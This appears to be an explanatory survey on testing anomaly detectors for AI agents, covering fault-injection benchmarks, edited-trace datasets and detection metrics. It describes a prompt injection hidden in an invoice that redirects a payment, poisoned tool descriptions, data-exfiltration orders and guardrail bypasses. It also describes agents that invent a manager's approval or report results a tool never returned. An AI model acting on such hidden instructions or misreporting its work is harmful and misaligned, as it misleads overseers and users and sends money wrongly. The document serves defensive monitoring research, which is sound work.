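# Evaluating anomaly detectors for AI agents: test workflows, attack and failure datasets, and metrics

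## What an anomaly detector for AI agents does, and what a test of one consists of

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as calling a software tool, and reading the result before choosing the next. An anomaly detector for agents is a separate program that reads the record of those actions and flags cases where something has gone wrong, whether through an attack, a broken tool or the agent's own mistake. Such detectors are now products. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, for example, was in private preview in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*.

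Testing a detector means running it on records whose true condition is known and counting how often its verdict is correct. The main difficulties are getting such records and deciding what counts as a correct verdict.

### An invoice workflow

Suppose a company has an agent that pays supplier invoices. A workflow is the whole chain of steps for this task, and a run is one execution of the workflow, from the request to the end. Each step is a model output, a tool call with its result, or a message between agents. The invoice workflow has eight steps.

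| Step | Action | Result in a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the email | A supplier asks for payment and attaches an invoice |
| 2 | Look up the supplier | The supplier's record, with a bank account ending in 4417 |
| 3 | Read the invoice | €4,200 due |
| 4 | Check the policy | Payments above €1,000 need a manager's approval |
| 5 | Ask for approval | The manager approves |
| 6 | Pay | €4,200 goes to account 4417 |
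| 7 | Log | The ledger has a new entry |
| 8 | Report | The user reads that the invoice is approved and paid |

The recorded steps, with their inputs, outputs, timing and status, form the trace, which many papers call a "trajectory". *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents each step as a thought, an action and an observation. Monitoring software usually divides the trace more finely, into nested units called spans. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 64 spans in a representative run of a system that answers questions from a database.

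The invoice run can go wrong in at least three ways. First, someone may hide text in the invoice that tells the agent to pay account 7750, for example in white letters on a white page. This is a prompt injection, text that poses as an instruction inside material the agent was only supposed to read. The agent reads it at step 3 and obeys it at step 6. Second, the lookup tool may return a stale record at step 2, with an account the supplier closed last year. Third, the agent may fail without anyone interfering. The manager never answers, the approval tool returns an empty reply at step 5, and the agent pays anyway and reports at step 8 that the manager approved.

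*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) includes a trace of a failure like the invented approval. A user asked a team of agents to look for anomalies in the water flow of an industrial chiller. The analysis tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the summary still reported a specific anomaly.

### Fault, anomaly and task failure

Dependability engineering distinguishes failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a delivered service deviates from correct service, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant and cause no error. The paper also notes that many errors never reach the outside of the system and so never become failures.

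For agents, the middle term becomes the anomaly, a run or step that departs from intended behaviour, whether or not the final answer is right. The fault is still the cause, planted or not, and the task failure is still the bad outcome. A fault can occur without an anomaly, and an anomaly can occur without a task failure. If the invoice was genuine and the manager was just at lunch, the run with the invented approval sends the right sum to the right account. It passes a check of the outcome even though the company paid without authorisation. There is a fault but no anomaly if the stale record contains an old telephone number that the agent never uses, and the bank account is current.

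Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, measured what share of anomalies occur in tasks that agents still complete. They had teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles in which a program could check every action against a known answer. Depending on the language model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents solved. Ma and colleagues call these anomalies silent. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, instead use "silent failure" to mean a failure that raises no clear error signal, which may well ruin the task.

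The labels in a test have to record one of the three. If they record only task failure, then catching the invented approval in the lucky run counts as a false alarm. A person also has to write down what the intended behaviour is. Pathak and colleagues count a run as anomalous if any agent or tool is invoked more than once. Under this strict rule, a run is anomalous if an invoice agent retries a supplier lookup after a timeout. Liu and colleagues also have a category for needless steps, but it applies only if a shorter run could have reached the same outcome.

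### Single steps and whole runs

A step-level detector assigns a verdict or a score to each step, while a workflow-level detector assigns one to the whole run, using relations between the steps.

Detecting the invented approval requires comparing steps. The agent made the payment at step 6 after an empty reply, although the policy at step 4 required an approval. The payment itself is well formed and sends the right amount to the right supplier, and the report at step 8 reads like any other. The hidden instruction also shows up as a mismatch, between the account in the supplier's record and the account that received the money.

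Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SKYNET*, use the history of network security to argue for workflow-level detection. Early intrusion detectors inspected each packet of data by itself and missed attacks that became visible only over a long session. Similarly, an attacker can spread a malicious plan over several agents so that each step looks acceptable. Help Net Security describes a milder case from Google in which a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has handed over the entire catalogue. That trace may contain no errors or explicit policy breaches, only an anomalous pattern of calls.

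The difference between the two types lies in what receives the verdict, and a step-level detector is free to read earlier steps before it judges the current one. Some detectors do both jobs. The one that Liu and colleagues built returns a verdict on the run together with the number of the first wrong step. (Setting the two types against each other takes a rule for turning step verdicts into run verdicts, which is a problem of its own.)

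A detector that takes in the whole run can still miss what is in it. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) began by turning each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging these over the run. One bad step among eight then contributes only an eighth of the average, and the order of the steps is lost. Standard detectors using pre-trained embeddings did poorly in that test.

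Some anomalies can't be detected from the trace alone. If the invoice prints no account number, the run with the stale record is consistent from beginning to end, and exposing the fault requires a clean run, meaning a fault-free run of the same input. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem with AgentChaosBench, a test set they built by planting ten types of fault in running agent systems. A corrupted tool output, for instance, was recognisable mainly by its difference from the clean run. When they also gave language models the clean run, recall rose by up to 55 percentage points for one fault, an oversized response that floods the model's context. The clean run did not solve the problem for a bypassed guardrail, a safety check that lets through a request it should block. A company monitoring live traffic seldom has a clean run to compare against.

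### Reading a prefix or a finished trace

A detector can wait for the run to end, or it can read the prefix, the part of the trace that exists so far. Zhang and colleagues' detector, SKYNET, can score the completed run once or rescore the prefix after every step. Liu and colleagues' detector runs at a fixed interval of steps. When it raises an alarm, the agent stops, returns to the state before the error and tries again.

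An alarm after step 6 comes too late to stop the invoice agent's payment, but a detector that judges only a prefix of the run has less evidence. When the empty reply arrives at step 5, nothing is wrong yet, because the agent may still wait or ask again. The onset, the first step at which the run is anomalous, is the payment itself. To prevent the loss, a detector would have to judge the payment call after the agent chooses it and before the tool executes it.

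Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that reads logs outside the live workflow, so the agent never has to wait for a verdict. Statistical models that need little compute pick out unusual sessions, a second layer analyzes those sessions, and a third examines individual tool calls. Because the verdict comes after the logged actions, it can be used to block only later ones.

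### What a test needs

A test needs normal and anomalous runs, a label for each run, a rule for scoring the detector's answers, and some trivial detectors for comparison. AgentChaosBench has most of these. Zhang and colleagues took five agent applications with five inputs each, and ran every input once without a fault and once with each of ten fault types. This produced 275 runs, 25 of them normal. They removed every mark from the traces that showed a fault had been injected, and kept the labels in a separate file. A program scores the detector's answers.

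Some tests lack normal runs. Advani tested detectors on two outside collections, RAS-Eval and Who&When, that supplied only anomalous runs, and so could report only the share of those runs that each detector caught. Two of the language models caught all 184 failures from Who&When, but a program that flags every run would also catch them all.

That program is the simplest trivial detector, yet on AgentChaosBench it would be right about 250 of 275 runs, an accuracy of 91%, without reading any traces. The benchmark's main score avoids this problem by requiring detectors to identify the type of fault. On that score, DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model that Zhang and colleagues tried, reached 24.8%, compared with an expected 10% for random guessing among ten types. Other trivial detectors flag the longest runs, or any run with an error status in its trace. The error rule should be included in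 every comparison because tool failures and timeouts produce error statuses, and a sophisticated detector that catches only those faults is no improvement on the rule.

### Recall, false alarms and the other measures

Take a test with 1,000 invoice runs, of which 100 are anomalous, and a detector that flags 125.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous runs | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
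| Normal runs | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts, and they apply to steps just as they do to runs:

- Recall, the share of anomalous runs that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.80.
- False-positive rate, the share of normal runs that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 45/900 = 0.05.
- Precision, the share of flagged runs that are anomalous: TP / (TP + FP) = 80/125 = 0.64.
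- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 93.5% here, but a detector that never flags anything would get 90%. F1 ignores true negatives, so it doesn't reward a detector for flagging nothing. However, where nearly all runs are anomalous, a detector that flags everything gets a high F1 (0.95 on AgentChaosBench). Some papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the anomalous and normal classes. Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of runs that are anomalous, so their values from a test won't hold in a deployment where failures are rarer.

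Most detectors produce a score, and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate together. The threshold in use, with the two rates that follow from it, is the operating point. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises all thresholds at once: it is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half:

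AUROC = P(s_anomalous > s_normal) + ½ P(s_anomalous = s_normal)

If two anomalous runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the anomalous run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one anomalous and one normal run, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector can have a good AUROC and still have no threshold that gives enough recall with few enough false alarms.

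### Three kinds of detector

Detectors differ in what they have to learn from, and this decides which runs a tester must supply.

Some detectors are fitted on normal runs only. SKYNET turns each run into a graph of steps and dependencies, groups the normal runs into 150 typical patterns, and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest pattern. The threshold is set from a chosen false alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, it is the score that 99% of the normal training runs stay below. Neither training nor setting the threshold requires failures, which is useful because failures are scarce and new ones keep appearing. The drawback is that a legitimate but unusual run looks like an anomaly. A detector trained on normal runs may still use failures to set its threshold. Advani, for example, trained Trajectory Guard on normal runs but picked its threshold on a set that contained artificial failures.

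Other detectors learn from labelled failures. They may be classifiers such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, or language models with additional training, like the one in TrajAD. They can pick up signals that are absent from any description of normal behaviour, but only for the kinds of failure in their training data.

The remaining kind is a language model prompted as a judge. It gets the trace and an instruction to look for errors, and needs no training, but it is slower and more expensive than the other kinds. Advani measured 557 to 735 milliseconds per run for judges reached over the internet, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard. Ma and colleagues put the cost of judges at about a hundred times that of conventional detectors.

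Four tests allow some comparison of the kinds.

| Test | Verdict on | Measure | Normal runs only | Labelled failures | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | steps | AUROC | 0.70 (best) | 0.88 (best) | 0.54–0.60 |
| Pathak and colleagues, stock-market agents | runs | macro-F1 | 0.96 (best) | 0.98 (best) | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | runs | macro-F1 | not tested | 0.82 | 0.31–0.70 |
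| Advani, artificial failures | runs | F1 | 0.53–0.92 | not tested | 0.81–0.95 |

Labels help detectors a great deal in the escape rooms but hardly at all in the stock-market runs, probably because the anomalies are of different kinds. In the stock-market runs, Pathak and colleagues label a run by its repeated calls, its errors and its departures from an expected path. They also give their detectors features such as the number of steps and tools, which repeated calls directly increase. A detector that has learned only how long normal runs are can therefore already find most of these anomalies. In the escape rooms, a failed action is often a plausible sentence with a wrong number in it.

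The judges' results differ for a similar reason. Advani had a language model insert out-of-place steps into good runs, such as a search for new applications to download in the middle of a request about phone contracts. A judge that understands the request can easily spot such a step, but to find the errors in the escape rooms, it would often have to redo the calculation. The judges in the table were also small or inexpensive models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on the same traces.

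## Injecting faults into running workflows

Testers can obtain anomalous runs with known labels by breaking something while an agent is working and recording what follows. This is called fault injection, and engineers have used it on ordinary computer systems for decades. With the invoice agent, a tester could make the supplier lookup return last year's bank account and let the run continue. Everything the agent does afterwards is its real response to the fault, whereas someone who rewrites a stored trace has to make up the later steps or generate them separately.

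AgentChaosBench, by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether a detector can work out from the trace what went wrong, whereas most fault injectors for agents measure how well the agent copes with the faults.

### From a working application to a labelled trace

The five applications in AgentChaosBench answer database questions, write books, produce social media posts, build landing pages and assess job candidates. They were chosen by Zhang and colleagues from a larger collection because they call real tools, pass work between agents, run long enough for a fault to spread, and have a success condition that a program can check. Each application has three to five agents, which all use the language model Qwen3.5-9B on a local server.

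An interceptor is a small program that sits between an agent and whatever the agent calls (tools, the model, guardrails or other agents). It receives a call or its result and can change it before passing it on, without any change to the agent's own code. Each injection has a target, an activation condition and an operator. For the stale bank account, the target would be the supplier lookup, the activation condition would be the first lookup in the run, and the operator would replace the tool's answer with the old record.

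| Fault | What the interceptor does | Expected signal in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Returns an error instead of a result | Error status on the tool call |
| Timeout between agents | Makes a delegated task exceed its time limit | Timeout error on the delegation |
| Tool latency | Delays a tool's result by about 15 seconds | Long tool call |
| Latency between agents | Delays another agent's reply by about 15 seconds | Long delegation |
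| Infinite loop | Makes the agent repeat a call, up to a limit | At least three calls with the same tool and input |
| Tool misroute | Sends a call to a different tool | Different tool from the clean run, incompatible data |
| Agent misroute | Sends a task to the wrong agent | Different recipient from the clean run |
| Context overflow | Adds an oversized response to the model's context | Output more than 1.3 times the clean size |
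| Output corruption | Alters the content of a tool's result | Different result from the clean run |
| Guardrail bypass | Lets through a request that the guardrail should block | A "pass" for a request that violates the policy |

The loop operator gives the repeated call its own reserved arguments so that the repetition doesn't disturb the text the model is generating. The misrouting operator has to send the call to a tool that behaves differently, because otherwise it injects no fault.

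When a fault fires, the injector writes the fault's type, affected span and location to a separate record, which becomes the label. Zhang and colleagues remove the injection markers from the traces and also withhold the folder names, because the files are sorted by fault type. By contrast, *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds an attribute to the affected span with the fault type and the rule that triggered it. This helps an engineer compare two runs, but a detector could read the answer from the trace. Removing these markers is necessary but may not be enough, since subtler differences caused by the way the dataset was built can remain.

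Since every input also ran once without a fault, each of the 250 faulty traces has a matching clean run, its clean pair.

### Checking that each fault left a signal

An injector can fail, or its fault can get lost in the run's normal activity, so a program compares each faulty trace with its clean pair and looks for the expected signal. When a case failed this audit, Zhang and colleagues repaired the injector and kept the case. Dropping the failed cases would have left only faults that were easy to see.

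The audit worked less well for delays between agents. A 15-second delay on a tool call is easy to measure because the call itself is short, and the median difference from the clean run was 15.0 seconds. But a delegation lasts as long as the other agent takes to do its work, which varies from run to run. Although the 15-second delay fired each time, the measured difference ranged from −3 to +26 seconds. Zhang and colleagues kept these cases in the benchmark as hard ones.

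These figures also weaken a claim the benchmark relies on, that differences between paired runs come from the fault because the input and the model are the same. If the time an unaffected agent takes can vary by 18 seconds, other things may vary too. An output 1.3 times the clean size is good evidence of an overflow only if two clean runs of the same input rarely differ by that much. The data include only one clean run per input, so checking this would require repeating the clean runs a few times.

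The audit also has access to the clean run, which most detectors lack. In the benchmark's main task, a detector gets only the faulty trace, so a fault can pass the audit and still be invisible to the detector.

### How well language models identified the faults

In that task, a language model reads one trace and returns a ranked list of possible faults. The traces are long, with a median of about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a maximum of about 638,000, so Zhang and colleagues also wrote a compact version. It has one line per span, listing the span's duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview.

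On the compact traces, DeepSeek-v4-pro's first answer named the right type of fault in 24.8% of runs. Uniform guessing among the eleven options, which include "no fault", would be right about 9% of the time. The model's first answer named the right component in 31% of the runs that had a labelled location, and got both the type and the component right in 22%. Four smaller Qwen models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, named the right type in 13.6% to 19.2% of runs. On the full traces, DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 21.6% for fault type and cost more than eight times as much.

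Results varied widely between fault types, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-v4-pro included the right type in its first three guesses for 24 of 25 tool failures and 23 of 25 timeouts, but for only one bypassed guardrail and no context overflows. The simple rule that flags any error status could probably find most of the tool failures and timeouts too, so the model did best on the faults that least require a language model. Zhang and colleagues left a rule-based detector to future work, so it is hard to tell how much the models contribute.

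DeepSeek-v4-pro listed a loop among its first three guesses in only 2 of 25 loop cases, even though the compact trace prints the number of identical calls on each line. The smallest Qwen model did so in 9. A rule that counts repeated tool calls should do much better, but it would have to ignore routine repetition. For example, one book-writing run contained 1,591 identical checks of an event queue, but its planted fault was a context overflow.

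### What a clean run adds

Zhang and colleagues also gave three of the Qwen models the matching clean trace alongside the faulty one. The share of faults that appeared in a model's first three guesses rose by 3.9 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 4.9 for the 4-billion one and 10.7 for the 14-billion one. The gains were largest for faults such as long outputs and slow tools, which are hard to recognise without a normal size or duration for comparison. Qwen3-14B's recall rose by 55 points for context overflow and 35 points for tool latency.

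Recall fell by 5 to 15 points for corrupted outputs. A plausible but wrong result differs from the clean one only in its wording or numbers, and the models couldn't distinguish errors from harmless variation.

The clean run also didn't help detectors find a bypassed guardrail, where recall stayed the same or fell by up to five points. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the guardrail in the clean run also passes a harmless request, so the forged pass looks identical. This fits poorly with their own audit rule, which requires the request to violate the policy. A working guardrail would block such a request in the clean run, so the clean trace would show a block and the injected one a pass. If both runs show a pass, either the request was harmless and the injection changed nothing, or the guardrail would have missed the violation anyway. In either case, comparing the traces can't reveal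 the fault, and a detector would need the policy to judge the request against.

### Faults in content and in messages

Most of the faults in AgentChaosBench are mechanical: something is slow, broken or sent to the wrong place. Other injectors concentrate more on content. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, sort twelve types of fault into three families by how visible they are to the agent:

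- Tool execution: timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and renamed fields.
- Data quality: results that are stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty.
- Security: hidden instructions, poisoned tool descriptions, false claims and orders to send user data to an outside address.

There are ten scenarios for each type, and an agent passes if it handles the fault properly, for instance by reporting an error instead of inventing a value. On average, the five agent configurations passed about nine in ten scenarios for tool execution and for security, but fewer than five in ten for data quality. In one scenario, a user asks for the current population of India and the injector substitutes the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five configurations reported it as current, even though the tool's result included the year. A detector would also have to notice the year, because it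 is the only sign of the fault in the tool's result.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, planted faults in the messages between agents. Their interceptor acts after one agent writes a message and before the next one reads it. It can drop the message, hold it past a deadline, replay an old one, corrupt the content or deliver only part of it. They ran 100 tasks with three language models and three arrangements of agents. Of the failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% continued past the fault with no immediate failure signal. The share was 76.2% for partial messages and zero when a message with evidence for the final decision was lost or late. A lost message usually stops something, but the next agent can still read and use an incomplete one. In one run, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required fields of evidence, and the final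 answer still matched the expected text.

The mix of faults affects a detector's average score as much as the choice of types. AgentChaosBench has 25 cases of each type, so explicit errors (the tool failures and timeouts) make up a fifth of its faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its mix on reported incidents. A language model classified 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Explicit errors made up 71.2% of the resulting mix. DeepSeek-v4-pro would probably score much higher on it, because it detects explicit errors well but little else. But public bug reports over-represent faults that persist and are easy to reproduce, as Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge, so neither mix measures failure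 rates in operation. Recall for each fault type is more informative than either average, and a company can weight those figures by how often it sees each fault.

### Fixed models and realistic variation

The agents in AgentChaosBench use greedy decoding, so the model always picks the most probable next token. This keeps paired runs as similar as possible but does not make them identical. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives two reasons why models on shared servers vary even at temperature 0, the setting for greedy decoding: rounding depends on the order of operations, and the calculation depends on how many requests the server processes together. It also reports that a local model replays exactly with a fixed seed and one request at a time. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) changed only the 16-bit number format that small models used for arithmetic, and between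 49% and 100% of prompts produced a different output.

Small differences can grow over a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the same agent at temperature 0 on a programming task. The first 93 tokens were identical, but the agent then took different approaches, and only one run succeeded.

Deployed agents usually vary more, because they choose tokens partly at random. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks at temperature 1.0, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. None of the 1,140 runs contained a fault. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments of the calls. Fewer than 5% of the final texts matched. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to whether the agent got the task right.

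A detector trained on greedy runs learns only a narrow part of this range of normal behaviour. It may flag harmless variation in deployment, and testing only on greedy runs wouldn't reveal the problem. Greedy runs help establish what a fault changed, but measuring the false-positive rate requires clean runs at the settings the deployed agent will use.

### Repeating runs when the agent is random

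When an agent's behavior varies between runs, one faulty run and one clean run are not enough to show that the fault caused the difference. *ReplayRCA* (2026) deals with a similar problem in diagnosis, testing whether changing one action would have saved a failed run. It replays the earlier actions to restore the state before that action, and checks that every observation matches byte for byte. It then continues the run five times with the new action and five times with the original one. The second set is a placebo that captures the agent's own chance of recovering and any effect of the restart.

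A fault injector can use the same design. For the invoice agent, a tester would restore the run to the point just before the supplier lookup, then continue it five times with the stale record and five times with the correct one. Suppose the agent fails three times with the stale record and once with the correct one, a difference of 40 percentage points. If the fault had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With five repetitions per record, the tester can therefore establish only strong effects for a single input, and has to pool results over many inputs to detect weaker ones.

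The delay experiment by Seyedghorban and colleagues shows the risk of omitting a placebo. They delayed one model call by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. They used 30 tasks, with five runs per condition. Runs with the delay took an average of 48.1 seconds longer than the baseline, which they interpret as a small delay cascading through later interactions. But the median increase was only 13.9 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the average, and such runs can also occur without a fault. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much of the 48 seconds is ordinary variation.

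Some testers instead remove part of the randomness. Mazumder and Lia store every tool response from a clean run, then replay them in the faulty run with exactly one changed. Any call without a stored response goes to the real tool. When they repeated 36 scenarios this way with the agents at temperature 0, every pass or fail stayed the same. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) goes further and uses a fully reproducible environment, where a single replay gives an exact answer without a confidence interval. However, the result holds only for an agent that always acts the same way. For a random agent, substituting one fixed action is different from letting the agent choose again.

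The injector also needs a control, because an extra program between the agent and its tools can slow or alter the run. If only the faulty runs pass through the injector, a detector may learn to recognise the injector instead of the faults. Zhou and colleagues sent the messages of their clean runs through the interceptor unchanged. Iannillo and colleagues compared runs without their injector to runs in which it was present but changed nothing. It added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per tool call, and none of 18 comparisons of task quality showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. One combination of agent and model came close to a significant difference, with slightly lower scores when the injector was present.

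### Faults that never fire and faults the agent survives

Labels should come from the record of which faults occurred, because some planned faults never happen. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faulty runs but excluded 318 from the analysis because they never received the fault, for example because the run ended before the targeted message. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition (12.2%) had no fault. The agent made no tool call in 29 of them, and in the other 26 the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never became active. Labels based on the experimental plan would mark all 55 as faulty, so a detector that correctly passed them would lose recall.

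The actual mix of faults can also differ from the planned one. Iannillo and colleagues gave persistent wrong outputs a weight of 12.5%, but these made up 28.9% of the faults that fired. An agent that gets a wrong answer without an error message tends to keep calling tools, and each call triggers the fault again. In a test of step-level detectors, a few long runs can therefore supply a large share of the faulty steps.

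A fault may also fire without making the run fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected network faults, rate limits and data faults, such as truncated or outdated responses, with a fixed probability at each tool call. Agents that alternate between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), while agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). In the message experiment, 1,457 runs succeeded even though the fault had visibly changed a later step.

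It is not obvious whether to label these runs by the fault or by the agent's behavior. If a lookup times out and the invoice agent retries, gets the right account and pays it, the run contains a fault but the agent behaved as intended. AgentChaosBench labels runs by their faults, which suits a detector meant to alert engineers to broken tools. AgentCheck judges the agent's behavior. The best agent it tested passed 105 of 120 faulty scenarios, so those runs would give a detector 120 positive cases if labeled by fault and 15 if labeled by behavior.

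Task success can't replace either label. Iannillo and colleagues describe an agent that had to list upcoming AI conferences while the injector blocked its tool. The agent answered from memory, and an automatic judge gave the answer 9.4 out of 10. This run is anomalous for a user who needs current dates, but it would be labeled normal based on the score.

Zhou and colleagues record separately whether the receiving agent got an altered or missing message, whether this changed a later state or action, and whether the task succeeded. A tester can then choose which of these to use as the label, depending on the detector's purpose, and check whether the ranking of detectors depends on that choice.

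### More than one fault in a run

AgentChaosBench injects one type of fault per run, and AgentCheck changes one tool response at a time. This makes the label clear, but real faults often occur together, as when an overloaded server causes both timeouts and truncated answers.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues corrupted a message in a chain of agents with a recovery mechanism that checked the evidence and requested it again. All 18 runs succeeded when only the first message was corrupted, but all 18 failed when the same fault also hit the replacement messages. Testing only single faults would have missed these failures.

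Gupta compared mixed faults with single types. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks with timeouts only, 97.5% with partial responses only, 93.75% with rate limits only and 96.25% with a mixture. Gupta suggests that variety may help agents adapt, but each percentage comes from 80 runs, so only two more runs succeeded with the mixture than with rate limits. The mixture's result is also close to the average of the other three (96.7%), as one would expect if mixing the faults had no effect of its own.

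Compound faults also complicate labeling. If a timeout at step 2 leads the invoice agent to use a backup tool, and the backup tool returns a stale record, a detector could reasonably identify either fault. The activation record therefore has to list every fault with its step, and evaluators have to decide before scoring whether identifying one of them is enough.

### Faults that leave nothing in the telemetry

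Some faults never appear in telemetry, the data that the monitoring software records. Zhou and colleagues ran 3,600 tests with disturbances in the lower layers of the network, such as lost or corrupted packets. In 36.0% of the tests, the receiving agent showed none of the symptoms that the researchers tracked. Many such faults are harmless because the network software repairs the damage, so a detector doesn't need to catch them.

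Other invisible faults do harm, such as the stale supplier record when the invoice shows no account number. When the trace lacks the true cause, an analysis may also blame something else. *CausalLoss-Fin* points out that tools for explaining financial agents' losses will attribute a loss from an infrastructure fault to one of the agent's own steps if those steps are the only causes they consider.

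An audit like the one in AgentChaosBench excludes most of these faults because it accepts only cases where the fault leaves a signal. Recall on the benchmark therefore covers only faults that leave a signal. If a quarter of the harmful faults in a deployment leave none, a detector with a recall of 0.80 on the rest catches only 60% of all harmful faults. Estimating the share of faults that leave no signal requires information from outside the trace, such as bank statements or customer complaints.

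## Making failures by editing recorded runs

Live fault injection requires a working application and a fresh run for every case. A tester can instead take the trace of a successful run, change one step, and have a language model write the steps that follow. This works without running the agent or its tools, so a tester can turn an existing collection of traces into tens of thousands of labelled failures. Liu and colleagues call this method perturb-and-complete and used it to build TrajBench, the dataset on which they trained and tested their detector, TrajAD.

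### From a good trace to a labelled failure

TrajBench's raw material came from AgentBank, a collection of expert traces for training agents. TrajBench covers 13 tasks in five domains: reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied tasks, in which the agent acts in a physical or simulated space. A language model first filtered out traces with incoherent reasoning, which left 34,436 of 37,625.

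Liu and colleagues then chose one step in each trace, preferably from the middle, so that a detector would need the earlier steps to judge it. The edit depended on the type of anomaly they wanted. The last column of the table shows each edit applied to the invoice agent.

| Anomaly type | Edit | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure, by reasoning | Replace a sound thought with a flawed one | At step 4, the agent misreads the €1,000 approval limit as €10,000 |
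| Task failure, by execution | Change an action to use a wrong tool or invalid parameters | At step 6, the payment call says €42,000 |
| Inefficiency | Insert a loop or detour that leaves the outcome unchanged | After step 2, the agent rereads the email and looks up the supplier again |
| Unwarranted continuation, impossible task | Remove a necessary tool or add conflicting constraints | The agent has no payment tool but reports a payment anyway |
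| Unwarranted continuation, finished task | Write "task completed" into a tool result, with an instruction to ignore it | The ledger shows that the invoice is paid, and the agent pays it again |

In the next stage, conditional completion, a strong language model receives the trace up to the edited step and writes the rest. The new steps must be consistent with the error, so after a flawed thought, the simulated agent goes on to act on it. The tester already knows which step contains the edit and what type of anomaly it represents, so no one has to label the trace by hand.

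The model successfully edited 31,742 traces. In the other cases it refused or returned badly formatted text. Liu and colleagues paired each edited trace with its original, which gave 63,484 traces, half of them normal.

People reviewed a sample of 500, with 100 from each domain. They agreed with the automatic label on the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and on its location in 94.5%. But confirming a label is easier than finding an error in an unmarked trace, and the review didn't assess whether a real agent would have behaved that way.

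### How well detectors did on the edited traces

TrajAD is Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained further on TrajBench. Liu and colleagues held back 10% of the samples from each task for testing, and TrajAD reached a macro-F1 of 0.818 on them. Without the further training, the same model scored 0.704. Other models that weren't trained on TrajBench scored lower, with 0.679 for Qwen3-8B, 0.642 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.307 for Phi-3-Mini. Phi-3-Mini's score is below the 0.333 that a program flagging every run would get on a balanced test.

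More training data improved results only up to a point. TrajAD scored 0.853 after training on 50,000 samples but 0.818 after training on the full set. Qwen3-8B scored 0.790 after training on the full set. Differences of a few hundredths between detectors on this test therefore deserve little weight.

Readers can't calculate TrajAD's false-positive rate from the published precision and recall, which are probably averages of some kind. If they described the anomalous class alone, Phi-3-Mini's precision of 0.678 and recall of 0.285 would imply a macro-F1 of about 0.54 on a balanced test, far above the reported 0.307.

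Pairing traces also creates a risk, because an edited trace shares every step before the edit with its original. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a detector may classify the test trace by how it differs from its pair, which it could not do with a new run in deployment. A split by sample, like the one Liu and colleagues describe, can separate pairs in this way. The problem is avoided by keeping both traces of a pair in the same set.

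To test whether TrajAD had learned something general, Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the embodied tasks and tested it on those tasks alone. Its macro-F1 was 0.831, compared with 0.709 for the untrained model and 0.838 for a version trained on all five domains. The detector evidently doesn't need examples from a domain to find edited steps there. However, the held-out failures came from the same types of edit and the same completion procedure as the training data. A detector that had learned to recognise the generating model's habits, one of several signs that can reveal an edited trace, would transfer just as well, so the result is weak evidence about failures from any other source.

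### What the label means

In an edited trace, the changed step counts as the error because the tester chose it. This label is well supported for inefficiency, since the original trace shows that a shorter run reaches the same outcome. It is weaker for task failure, because it is correct only if the task fails, and no program checked whether it would.

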